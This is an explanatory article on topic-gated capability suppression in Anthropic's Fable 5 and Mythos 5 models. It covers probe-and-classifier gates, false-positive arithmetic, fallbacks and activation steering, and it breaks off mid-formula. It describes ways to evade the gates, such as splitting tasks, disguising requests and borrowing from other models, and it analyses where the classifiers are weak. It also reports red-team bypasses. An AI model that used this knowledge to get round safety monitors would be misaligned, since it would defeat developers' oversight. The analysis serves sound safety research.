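# Can topic-gated capability suppression survive split-up tasks and disguised requests?

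## What topic-gated suppression is, and what it would mean for it to survive

Topic-gated suppression lets a developer release a strong AI model to the public while limiting what it can do in a restricted subject, such as cyberattack or dangerous biology. The developer runs a detector alongside the model, and when the detector classifies a request as part of that subject, the system withholds or weakens the model's ability in it. The user gets the model's full ability on all other requests.

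The detector is the gate, and the suppression step is whatever the system does after the gate fires. The system can refuse, fall back to a less capable model, change the prompt, or swap in a small set of altered weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). It can also use activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text.

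### One model under two names

The main real case dates from June 9, 2026, when Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released a single model in two configurations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying weights. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, beginning with Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 went on general release, with gates on four subjects:

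- cybersecurity;
- biology and chemistry;
- distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers;
- frontier AI development, for example building the software that trains a large model from scratch, or designing the chips for it.

In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, and the user sees a notice. The Messages API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a category, but outside developers can opt in to the fallback. The AI-development gate was initially hidden from users, but two days after launch Anthropic changed it to a visible fallback like the others.

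Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. That performance is the commercial reason for the arrangement, but it also creates the risk, because every request that passes reaches the full model.

Anthropic deliberately set the gates to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin". Each harmless request that the gate flags is a false positive. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and it went further in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), also from Anthropic, acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

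Anthropic has since moved the boundaries several times. An update on August 7 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, although virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on September 1, describes a cyber gate that lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but keeps a wide safety margin elsewhere. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, keeps the same basic design, with one underlying model and strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public version. Because the boundaries keep changing, any test result for "Fable" applies to the gate in place when the test was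 run.

### Two things it is not

Topic-gated suppression differs from trained refusal, though people often confuse the two. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and that tendency is built into the weights and needs no detector. Anthropic measured it separately by giving both configurations harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Mythos 5, with no deployment safeguards running, gave a harmless response 97.09% of the time. Fable 5, with its gates on, scored 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. A refusal from Fable 5 is therefore not in itself evidence that a gate fired. The similar scores don't show how well the gates work, because the test covers many areas outside the gated subjects, such as mass violence, and because the fallback model scores about the same.

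Topic-gated suppression can also be confused with a model that never learned the subject. A developer can try to filter a topic out of the training data, or remove the knowledge afterwards, which is called unlearning. If that works, the model has no knowledge of the topic for a clever user to reach, whereas a gate leaves the knowledge in place. In one test that Anthropic ran without safeguards, Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into working exploits in 88.4% of 250 trials. Fable 5 is the same model, so it has this ability too.

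Keeping the ability in the model lets the developer give it to vetted users by switching a gate off, but withholding it from everyone else then depends on the gate working.

### A ban on cheese, and three ways around it

The real subjects are unsuitable for a detailed example, so suppose a developer forbids its strongest model from helping anyone make cheese. Making a simple fresh cheese takes four steps: heating milk, adding an acid such as lemon juice, draining the curds, and salting them. Ordinary cooks ask about each of these steps for other dishes, since they heat milk for custard, sour it for pancakes, strain yoghurt, and salt most of what they cook.

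A gate can easily catch a request for a paneer recipe and send it to a weaker model. A question about why milk curdled when someone added lemon is harder to classify. If the gate blocks it, a user who only wants to fix a sauce gets worse help for no reason. If the gate allows all such questions, a patient user can piece together a cheese recipe from the answers. The developer can trade off these two errors by setting the safety margin, but no setting removes the overlap between innocent questions and parts of a disguised request.

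Any technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold is a jailbreak. Three broad routes matter here.

In decomposition, a user splits the restricted task into steps that each look harmless, then combines the answers. The would-be cheesemaker, for example, asks four cooking questions instead of asking for a recipe. The natural defence is a stateful monitor, a safeguard that assesses a request together with earlier ones from the same conversation or from several.

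A disguised request keeps the task whole but hides its subject through wording, framing or encoding. Our cook might describe the product without using the word "cheese". Anthropic expects such requests in biology and warns that sophisticated actors there know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

The third route uses other models. The cook gets most of the recipe from a model with no cheese rule, then asks the strong model only the one innocuous question that remains. The developer's gate never processes the rest of the recipe, so even a good gate has little information to act on.

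### Why the gate carries the weight

A short formula describes the whole arrangement:

P(help withheld) = P(gate fires) × P(suppression works, given that the gate has fired)

Suppose the gate for the cheese ban catches 95% of requests and the suppression step works on 90% of those. The system then withholds help 85.5% of the time. If users reword their requests so that the gate catches only 40%, that figure falls to 36%, even though the suppression step hasn't changed. Making that step perfect would raise the figure only to 40%. A request that the gate misses reaches the full model, where the only remaining safeguards are trained refusal and any later review of the logs.

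Fable 5's cyber gate flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%) on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to build exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations) screens all traffic, and a separate language model reviews what the probe flags. The catch rate is impressive, but it describes whole runs, not single messages. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model can do some work before the block. These were also plain benchmark runs, so the 99.3% is the catch rate for undisguised requests. Anthropic noted that its launch cyber evaluations involved no attempts to evade the safeguards.

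When the suppression step is a fallback, a weaker model still answers, so the system withholds only the difference in capability between the two models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning to complete the high-risk requests passed to it, but Anthropic's own scores show that the gap varies by test. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 8.8% of trials against 88.4% for Mythos 5, so a fallback withholds nearly all of the capability. It withholds very little on CyberGym, where the task is to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1% against 83.8%. The gap also changes as the fallback model improves. Anthropic places the cyber abilities of Opus 5 between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and has given Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5.

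Anthropic concludes from all this that Fable 5 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8. Uplift means how much further a person gets with a model than with what they could otherwise use. The conclusion follows for requests that the gate catches, but disguise and decomposition are attempts to send requests that it does not catch. Borrowing from other models may instead leave both probabilities unchanged and reduce how much help a person needs from the gated model.

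### Four meanings of "survive"

Whether suppression survives these tactics depends on how much one asks of it. The later sections report the evidence against four standards:

1. No bypass at all. Nobody gets restricted help past the safeguards by any means.
2. No universal bypass. A jailbreak is task-specific if it works on one task and universal if it works across a whole class of them. Under this standard the former are tolerable and the latter are not.
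3. No cheap bypass. Ways through exist, but they are too slow and costly to use at scale.
4. No useful bypass. People who get through gain no uplift.

Fable 5 failed the standard of no bypass before its release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, got answers to single cyberattack queries within a few hours of testing the final launch safeguards. Anthropic never promised to meet that standard, and wrote in its launch post that it is "likely impossible" to completely prevent even universal jailbreaks.

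The case for worrying mostly about universal bypasses depends on misuse requiring many queries. In the threat model behind its earlier weapons safeguards, Anthropic assumed that a person trying to build a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a bypass that worked for only one question would not be enough. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by June 30, though the UK institute had extended its early result partway into multi-step work after about two more days. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic says in its summary that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. "Critical severity" is a category on a severity scale, so this claim does not mean that there is no universal jailbreak.

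Anthropic's standard is that the remaining jailbreaks should be slow and expensive enough for it to detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It expects its cyber gate to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Such a short delay is useful only if somebody is watching during those days and can repair the gate quickly, which helps explain why Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class.

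The uplift standard was first tested publicly within a week of launch. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access to both for everyone. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The safeguards had failed a "no bypass" standard, but on Anthropic's evidence the bypass gave almost no uplift. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique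 in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives in routine coding.

In July Anthropic used this approach in a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with industry partners. The scale scores a technique on capability gain (uplift), breadth, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. If a technique scores zero for capability gain, the finding counts as informational only, regardless of its other scores.

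The uplift standard is weak because its baseline changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but the same result today scores zero because every scanner already detects the flaw. A gate can therefore come to meet the standard without improving, once freely available models catch up with the gated model.

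## How the gate recognises a restricted topic

Fable 5's cyber gate has two stages. A probe screens all traffic, and a classifier, which is a separate language model, reviews whatever the probe flags. The gate then combines their verdicts. Anthropic modelled it on its constitutional classifiers, older safeguards meant to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic describes the cyber gate in only a few paragraphs, so the best guide to how it works is research on its predecessor, especially *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The final system in that paper guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 against weapons requests, so its error rates don't carry over to Fable, but the components are the same.

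### The probe

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes thousands of activations for each one. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The a's are the activations at the current token. The w's and b are numbers that the probe learned in training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. Take an invented probe that reads just two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and b = −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82. Real probes read far more than two. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer of the model and got worse results when they used fewer layers. (Some steering methods use a close relative of the probe, a condition vector,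 as their gate.)

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 46 layers. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe is harder than running one because each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange, but the probe must score every token as the reply is generated. Suppose a conversation under the cheese ban starts with the price of milk and ends with a paneer recipe. The whole conversation is labelled "harmful", so ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the milk prices a low score, even though they are harmless.

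To deal with this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw score z over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not trigger the gate by itself. They also weighted each position in the training loss in proportion to eᶻ. A position with an average score of +3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3, so the milk prices barely affect the result. The weighting also heavily penalises confident false alarms, which matters because a single flag blocks everything after it.

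The resulting probe let through roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, almost matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Because the attempts were recorded, nobody was adapting to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the classifier did, which is one reason to have a second stage.

### Why the cheap stage comes first

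Most traffic has nothing to do with the restricted subject, and running a language model over all of it wastes computing power. With the probe in front, the language-model classifier reads only what the probe escalates. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them, on a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, which is fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated.

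The first stage can tolerate so many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check. But it must cost almost nothing to run. In an earlier version, Cunningham and colleagues used a small language model as the first stage, and it accounted for about 77% of the system's total cost even though the larger second-stage model read a tenth of the traffic.

The second stage does not overrule the first. For escalated exchanges, the final score is

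z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Combining a probe with a language-model classifier works better than using either alone or combining two such classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The probe uses the guarded model's internal processing, while the classifier uses only the text.

This design has a weakness that matters for disguised requests. An exchange that the probe doesn't escalate never reaches the classifier, so

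P(gate fires) = P(probe escalates) × P(system blocks, given escalation)

As an invented example, if the probe escalates 98% of restricted requests and the classifier catches 97% of those, the gate catches about 95% overall. If a change of wording cuts the probe's share to 50%, the gate can't catch more than half, however good the classifier is. Even a request that is only just escalated is harder to catch, because the probe's low score lowers the final score. Developers therefore set the first threshold low. In the earlier two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues chose it so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of their own red-team examples (attacks made by people or programs to test a system).

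### Judging the reply together with the request

The first generation of constitutional classifiers used one classifier for the user's prompt and another that checked the model's reply without the prompt. Some replies can't be understood without the question. For example, "Drain it overnight, then salt it" is a step in making cheese if the question was about curdled milk, but on its own it could refer to aubergines. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this weakness by getting the model to answer in terms that looked innocent out of context.

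An exchange classifier replaced the pair. It assesses the prompt, then reassesses the conversation after each batch of tokens as the model generates its reply. Requests that hide their subject from a prompt filter often become recognisable during the reply, because the model has to reassemble the question to answer it.

To compare designs, the researchers paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that worked across eight weapons-related questions. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

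| Gate design | Compute cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

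The clearest result is the saving in compute. The final system uses about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first paper on the approach, reported 23.7% extra compute relative to running the model, and extra refusals in 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations. The older design, once rebuilt with fresh thresholds, was already down to 0.073%, so most of the fall in refusals since that paper did not come from the new architecture.

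The gain in robustness is less certain than it appears in the table. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. With only one discovery, the rate is uncertain. At the rate found for the two language models in sequence, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn up between one and two high-risk vulnerabilities. Even at the oldest design's rate, that many attempts would turn up one or none about 12% of the time, if discoveries come at random. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two language models, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

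### What the gate learns from

A gate learns what counts as a cyberattack from training examples. For Fable 5, Anthropic started with a set of exchanges that broke its cyber rules and created variations that imitated the jailbreaks it worried about most. Over several rounds, it then ran automated red-teamers against the classifiers and added their attacks to the training data. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools, because it considers them the route to widespread abuse.

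Training fits the weights to these examples and doesn't constrain how the probe scores requests unlike them. If the cheese gate was trained on thousands of recipe requests, it will probably recognise a request for a cheese that wasn't among them, because that request resembles the others. The probe will also score a food chemist's question about how acid makes proteins clump together, but that question doesn't resemble the recipe requests, so the examples give no reason to trust the score.

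More training examples of the same kind may not help much. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their data and saw no improvement when they added more. They suggest improving the training set with automated red-teaming and data closer to real traffic. Their recorded test used attempts from people whose work was not in the training data, so the gate can generalise to new attackers. However, those attackers wanted the same class of weapons information and worked under similar rules.

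The emphasis on long tasks may also leave the gate weaker against short requests. Anthropic wanted to stop sustained attacks, and the UK AI Security Institute succeeded fastest against Fable 5 with single questions. That is consistent with a gate trained on relatively few short requests, but Anthropic doesn't draw the connection, and it may have decided that it could tolerate single answers getting through.

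Automated red-teaming broadens the training set, but only with the kinds of attack the red-teamers think of. Developers can't train on a new kind until it has got through or at least been discovered. Anthropic made this sort of repair when it retrained its classifier after the Amazon report.

### Where to put the threshold

The gate outputs a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it fires. Cunningham and colleagues based their threshold on false alarms, setting it so that a classifier would flag one in a thousand ordinary chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. That threshold then determined the catch rate. For Fable 5, Anthropic instead prioritised coverage over precision to launch sooner.

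In its August post on biology, Anthropic sorts requests into four bands: clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use (usable for good or harm), and clearly harmful. The gate is meant to catch the last two. Because its scores are imprecise, a threshold exactly at the edge of the dual-use band would miss some of those requests. Anthropic therefore adds a safety margin by setting the threshold inside the "very likely benign" band, which blocks part of that band too. A classifier that separates the bands more accurately can achieve the same catch rate with a smaller margin.

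Even a small false-positive rate does a lot of damage when misuse is rare. Suppose a model gets a million requests a day, and 100 of them are real misuse. The gate catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. That makes 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so more than 99% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. In general, if r is the share of requests that are misuse, c the catch rate and f the false-positive rate, then

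share of flags that are correct = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05% still leaves about 500 false flags a day, and only 16% of flags are correct. For half of them to be correct, the gate could flag at most about one harmless request in 10,500. Improving the catch rate would hardly help, because the gate misses only five cases of misuse a day.

A flag is therefore only weak evidence that the user intends harm. In the first example, the gate flags about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one, so banning everyone it flags would mostly punish innocent users. A fallback is a milder response that suits such weak evidence, because innocent users still get an answer.

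Designing a gate to look for a topic knowingly makes this problem worse. Cunningham and colleagues' first stage looks for jailbreak attempts, and they contrast it with an OpenAI safeguard whose first stage only checks whether the content relates to biology. The Fable probe, as Anthropic later described it, is similar to the OpenAI safeguard because it escalates whatever it flags as "cyber related". A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful intention, but nearly everyone who asks about biology is harmless. If the second stage also flags requests by topic, almost all its flags will be false positives, even if it identifies the topic correctly every time.

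### The price of a wide gate

At launch, Anthropic said that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions had a fallback, while the Sonnet 4.5 weapons gate refused 0.05% of queries. Part of the difference is that a session contains many queries. At 20 queries per session, a refusal rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 1% of sessions. Fable also had several new gates, all set to trigger broadly. Whatever the exact share of sessions with a fallback, very few of the affected users can have been attackers. Even if one session in a thousand involved misuse and the gates caught every one, at a 5% flag rate 49 out of 50 flagged sessions would have involved no misuse.

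The average also doesn't show that most users rarely noticed the gates, while biologists lost nearly all use of the model in their own field. Anthropic knew this would frustrate them, but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everybody else.

Legitimate and harmful uses of biology are also hard to separate. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone developing a drug and someone planning harm can ask the same question about such a toxin, and no threshold can separate two requests with the same wording and score.

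Programmers encountered a different form of the gates. When Fable 5 came back in July, many users thought Anthropic had made it less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on the later Fable 5.1, reports that an outside benchmarking group took a day to find that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic listed both configurations in one results table, where Fable 5.1, the public version, scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributes the gap in a footnote to cyber safeguards, which paddo says trigger on tasks with no cyber content. Fable's benchmark scores therefore partly reflect the performance of its fallback model.

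A user whom the gate diverts by mistake may get a fallback model that is easier to attack as well as less able. In Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, paddo notes, every successful attack was against the fallback model.

The gate can fire on material that the user didn't write. Claude Opus 5 has the same kind of two-stage cyber gate, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the gate checks everything the model reads, including files, memory, search results and connected tools. Any of these can trigger a fallback. The gate can therefore catch a restricted request hidden in this material, but it can also fire on an ordinary question because of a file the model opened while answering.

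### The August narrowing

Anthropic's August 7 update cut biology fallbacks by 85%, mostly for everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and for health professionals' clinical tasks. The gate still restricted professional research and drug development.

Besides moving the threshold, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of rules that defines safeguarded and permitted content, and described the benign uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the draft. Anthropic then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The work took several weeks, which gives some idea of how fast a developer can carefully change what a classifier restricts.

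The 85% figure covers only false positives. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its post doesn't say what share of this research was caught before or after the change. A gate can have fewer false positives because it is more accurate or because it is more lenient. The rewritten rules and the retraining suggest that accuracy improved, but they don't show whether, or by how much, the gate also became more lenient.

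When Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, Axios again reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This figure probably refers to the August change, not a further cut, because Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed the cyber gate to let everyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but it still blocked searches of compiled binaries, the form that a machine runs. The reason is that defenders tend to have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries, but blocks their searches too.

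Anthropic checked the new boundary by sampling cyber-related traffic from two earlier models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and having a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 had, though more than Opus 5 did. On a separate set of harmful cyber examples, the gate did so well that Anthropic calls the test fully saturated. This is reassuring about the kinds of request in the test, but the test can no longer show whether one version of the gate is better than another.

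Anthropic's two descriptions of these changes use "false positive" differently. The Fable 5.1 system card applies the term to uses that the classifier is "not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks as part of its safety margin. The August post counts those requests as false positives. The card can therefore report fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and also a wide safety margin, within which harmless requests are still blocked.

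The fallback model now depends on the subject. When Fable 5 launched, the apps sent both flagged cyber and flagged biology requests to Opus 4.8. By August, biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5, which has no biology fallback of its own because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. Flagged cyber requests on Fable 5.1 still went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Firefox results suggest why it didn't send those to Opus 5 too. Opus 5 built full exploits in 52.4% of trials, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8 in the earlier tests and 98.0% for Mythos 5.1. Sending cyber requests to Opus 5 would have restored about half of the exploit-building capability that the gate was meant to withhold.

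In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that safeguards are still all that separates Fable 5.2, the current public version, from Mythos 5.2. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic widens access by inviting organisations doing beneficial cyber or biomedical work to apply for Mythos through its expanded verification programmes. Vetting can help a biologist with a legitimate dual-use question in a way that a finer classifier can't, because it adds information about the person that the request doesn't contain.

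## What suppression does to the model, and the limits of activation steering

Refusal and fallback keep the strong model from answering a flagged request. The other suppression steps weaken its answer through an added instruction, activation steering, or a small set of extra weights (parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT). *10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic listed these three methods for the AI-development gate that it briefly kept hidden.

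| Suppression step | What the user still gets | What a mistaken trigger costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | The whole answer, but the user knows it is missing |
| Fallback | A weaker model's ordinary answer | The gap between the two models on that task |
| Prompt modification | The strong model's answer, written under an extra instruction | An evasive or incomplete answer |
| Steering | The strong model's answer, computed from altered activations | A fluent answer that may contain errors |
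| PEFT | The strong model's answer, computed with extra weights | Whatever ability the extra weights reduce |

Refusal and fallback inconvenience users in predictable ways. Anthropic tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates in offensive cybersecurity, so a programmer in that field can plan around them. The other three methods leave the strong model running with its abilities intact, so the weakening has to work on every flagged request.

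An added instruction is the easiest of the three to set up, but it competes with whatever the user writes. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions with steering as ways to keep a concept out of a model's answers. Scores ran from 0 to 2 and rewarded leaving the concept out while still writing a fluent, relevant answer. On Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the instruction scored 1.258 and steering 1.031. When the researchers tried 20 stricter rules and had users tell the model to ignore them, the instruction's score dropped to 0.275, while steering scored 0.734. Larger models did worse with the instruction because they are better at following the user's instructions as well as the developer's.

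PEFT changes the weights themselves. LoRA, its most common form, replaces a large weight matrix W with W + αAB, where A and B are thin matrices and α sets the strength of the change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-4 LoRA adds 32,768 numbers, about 0.2% of the original. A server can load these only for flagged requests, though this takes some extra computing time. Wu and colleagues trained LoRAs to add concepts to answers but did not test them for suppression, so their results don't show how well a LoRA would work behind a gate.

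Steering makes the most troublesome mistakes, because the user may not notice them. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) steered models away from facts about invented authors. One author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. A steered model with 3 billion parameters produced a fluent answer in which the mother was a florist and the father a chef. That is a success if the developer wants to hide the fact, but if the gate has fired by mistake, the user gets a false answer and has no reason to doubt it.

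### How a steering vector works

At each layer, a model represents the current token as a list of activations called the hidden state, h. A steering vector v is another list of the same length. Steering adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + α·v

To get v, researchers collect two sets of texts that differ in the property they want to control, run the model on both, and record the hidden states. The simplest method subtracts the average hidden state of one set from that of the other.

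Suppose a model has only two activations per token, which average (3, 1) on cheese recipes and (1, 1) on other recipes. The difference is v = (2, 0), so only the first activation distinguishes cheese. When someone asks about paneer, the hidden state is (2.8, 0.4). Adding αv with α = −0.5 changes it to (1.8, 0.4), which is nearer to the other recipes. With α = −2 it becomes (−1.2, 0.4), which is far from both groups. The layers above were trained on few such values, so they may produce nonsense.

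α is therefore a trade-off. If it is too small the answer hardly changes, and if it is too large the text falls apart.

The choice of layer matters too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, using steering to restore honesty and compassion in a model instructed to be dishonest or dismissive. Steering worked best around layers 26 to 29. In the compassion experiments, adding a strong vector to every token at layers beyond 30 produced badly incoherent text. Turani and colleagues got their best results in the first quarter of the layers, and suggest that models encode facts about particular people earlier than general behaviour.

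### Conditional activation steering

Plain steering affects every request. A vector that makes a model refuse will make it refuse to name two countries that use the euro. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a gate to fix this. Their method, CAST, uses the formula

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h))·α·v

The symbols mean:

- h is the hidden state before steering, and h′ the state after it.
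- c is the condition vector, which represents the subject that should trigger steering.
- proj_c h is the projection of h onto c, the part of h that lies along c. It equals c multiplied by (c·h)/(c·c).
- sim is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.
- f is a switch. It is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise.
- v is the behaviour vector, for example one that produces refusals, and α is its strength.

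For example, take h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0). The projection is (3, 0), and its cosine similarity with h is 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. If θ is 0.5, then f = 1 and the model adds α·v. If θ is 0.7, then f = 0 and nothing changes. In practice, Lee and colleagues also applied a tanh function to the projection, which made the results more predictable. Once the condition is met, the model adds α·v at every later step of the reply.

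The two vectors come from different examples. For v, the researchers combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals or compliant answers to make 10,000 contrasting pairs. For c, they used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories, each matched with a harmless one. For each vector, they centred the hidden states and took the direction of greatest variation. They then searched for the best layer and threshold, and for whether the switch should fire above or below that threshold. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the best switch was at layer 7 and fired when the similarity fell below 0.048.

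Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, and only 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%. Qwen 1.5 Chat refused 90.7% of harmful prompts, up from 45.8%, and only 2.2% of harmless ones, up from 0%.

CAST worked less well when subjects were close in meaning. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the condition for refusal, so that a model would answer on one subject and refuse everything else. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech is further in meaning from the other categories. This suggests that CAST would have trouble with a subject like cyberattack, which shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary programming.

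When the switch fires, CAST makes the model refuse. The method is flexible and takes little compute, but the user gets the same thing as from any other refusal, and the model is as capable as before.

### Weak results against simple baselines

Refusal is one of the easier things to steer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison of methods, using 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to unrelated questions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

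| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the best steering method | 0.543 |
| Difference between two averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

The subtraction recipe described above scored about a quarter as high as prompting. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into separate concepts, scored even lower, although a reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that they can beat simple baselines. Better training has since narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. In the later study by Wu and colleagues, a single steering vector scored 1.269 on Gemma 3 27B, while prompting scored 1.547.

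These scores measure how well each method adds a concept, but a developer who wants to suppress a subject needs to remove one. Prompting's lead over steering also may not hold when users argue against the instruction. The AxBench ranking is a reason to doubt that steering is precise, but it is little evidence of how steering would compare with a gated instruction under attack.

### Damage as the strength rises

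For every steering method in AxBench, a higher strength made answers less relevant to the question. Herbster and colleagues saw similar damage in much larger models. Adding the same vector to every token reduced general ability more than their two selective methods did, and in long conversations it made the model repeat itself.

A gate confines this damage to flagged requests. Turani and colleagues removed the gate from their system, merged its vectors into one and applied the merged vector to every request. The score for retained knowledge fell from 0.60 to zero on a 1-billion-parameter model and from 0.67 to 0.52 on a 3-billion-parameter model. With the gate, both models kept their original scores. This is the best argument for steering as a suppression step, since a developer can steer strongly on flagged requests and leave the rest alone. But confining the damage also means that the quality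 of answers after a false positive gets little attention, because a general benchmark contains few false positives.

A newer approach is to steer fewer activations. CAST decides when to steer, but then adds the whole vector, including to activations that have nothing to do with the unwanted behaviour. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, added two filters:

h′ = h + α·g(h)·(m₁ ⊙ m₂) ⊙ v

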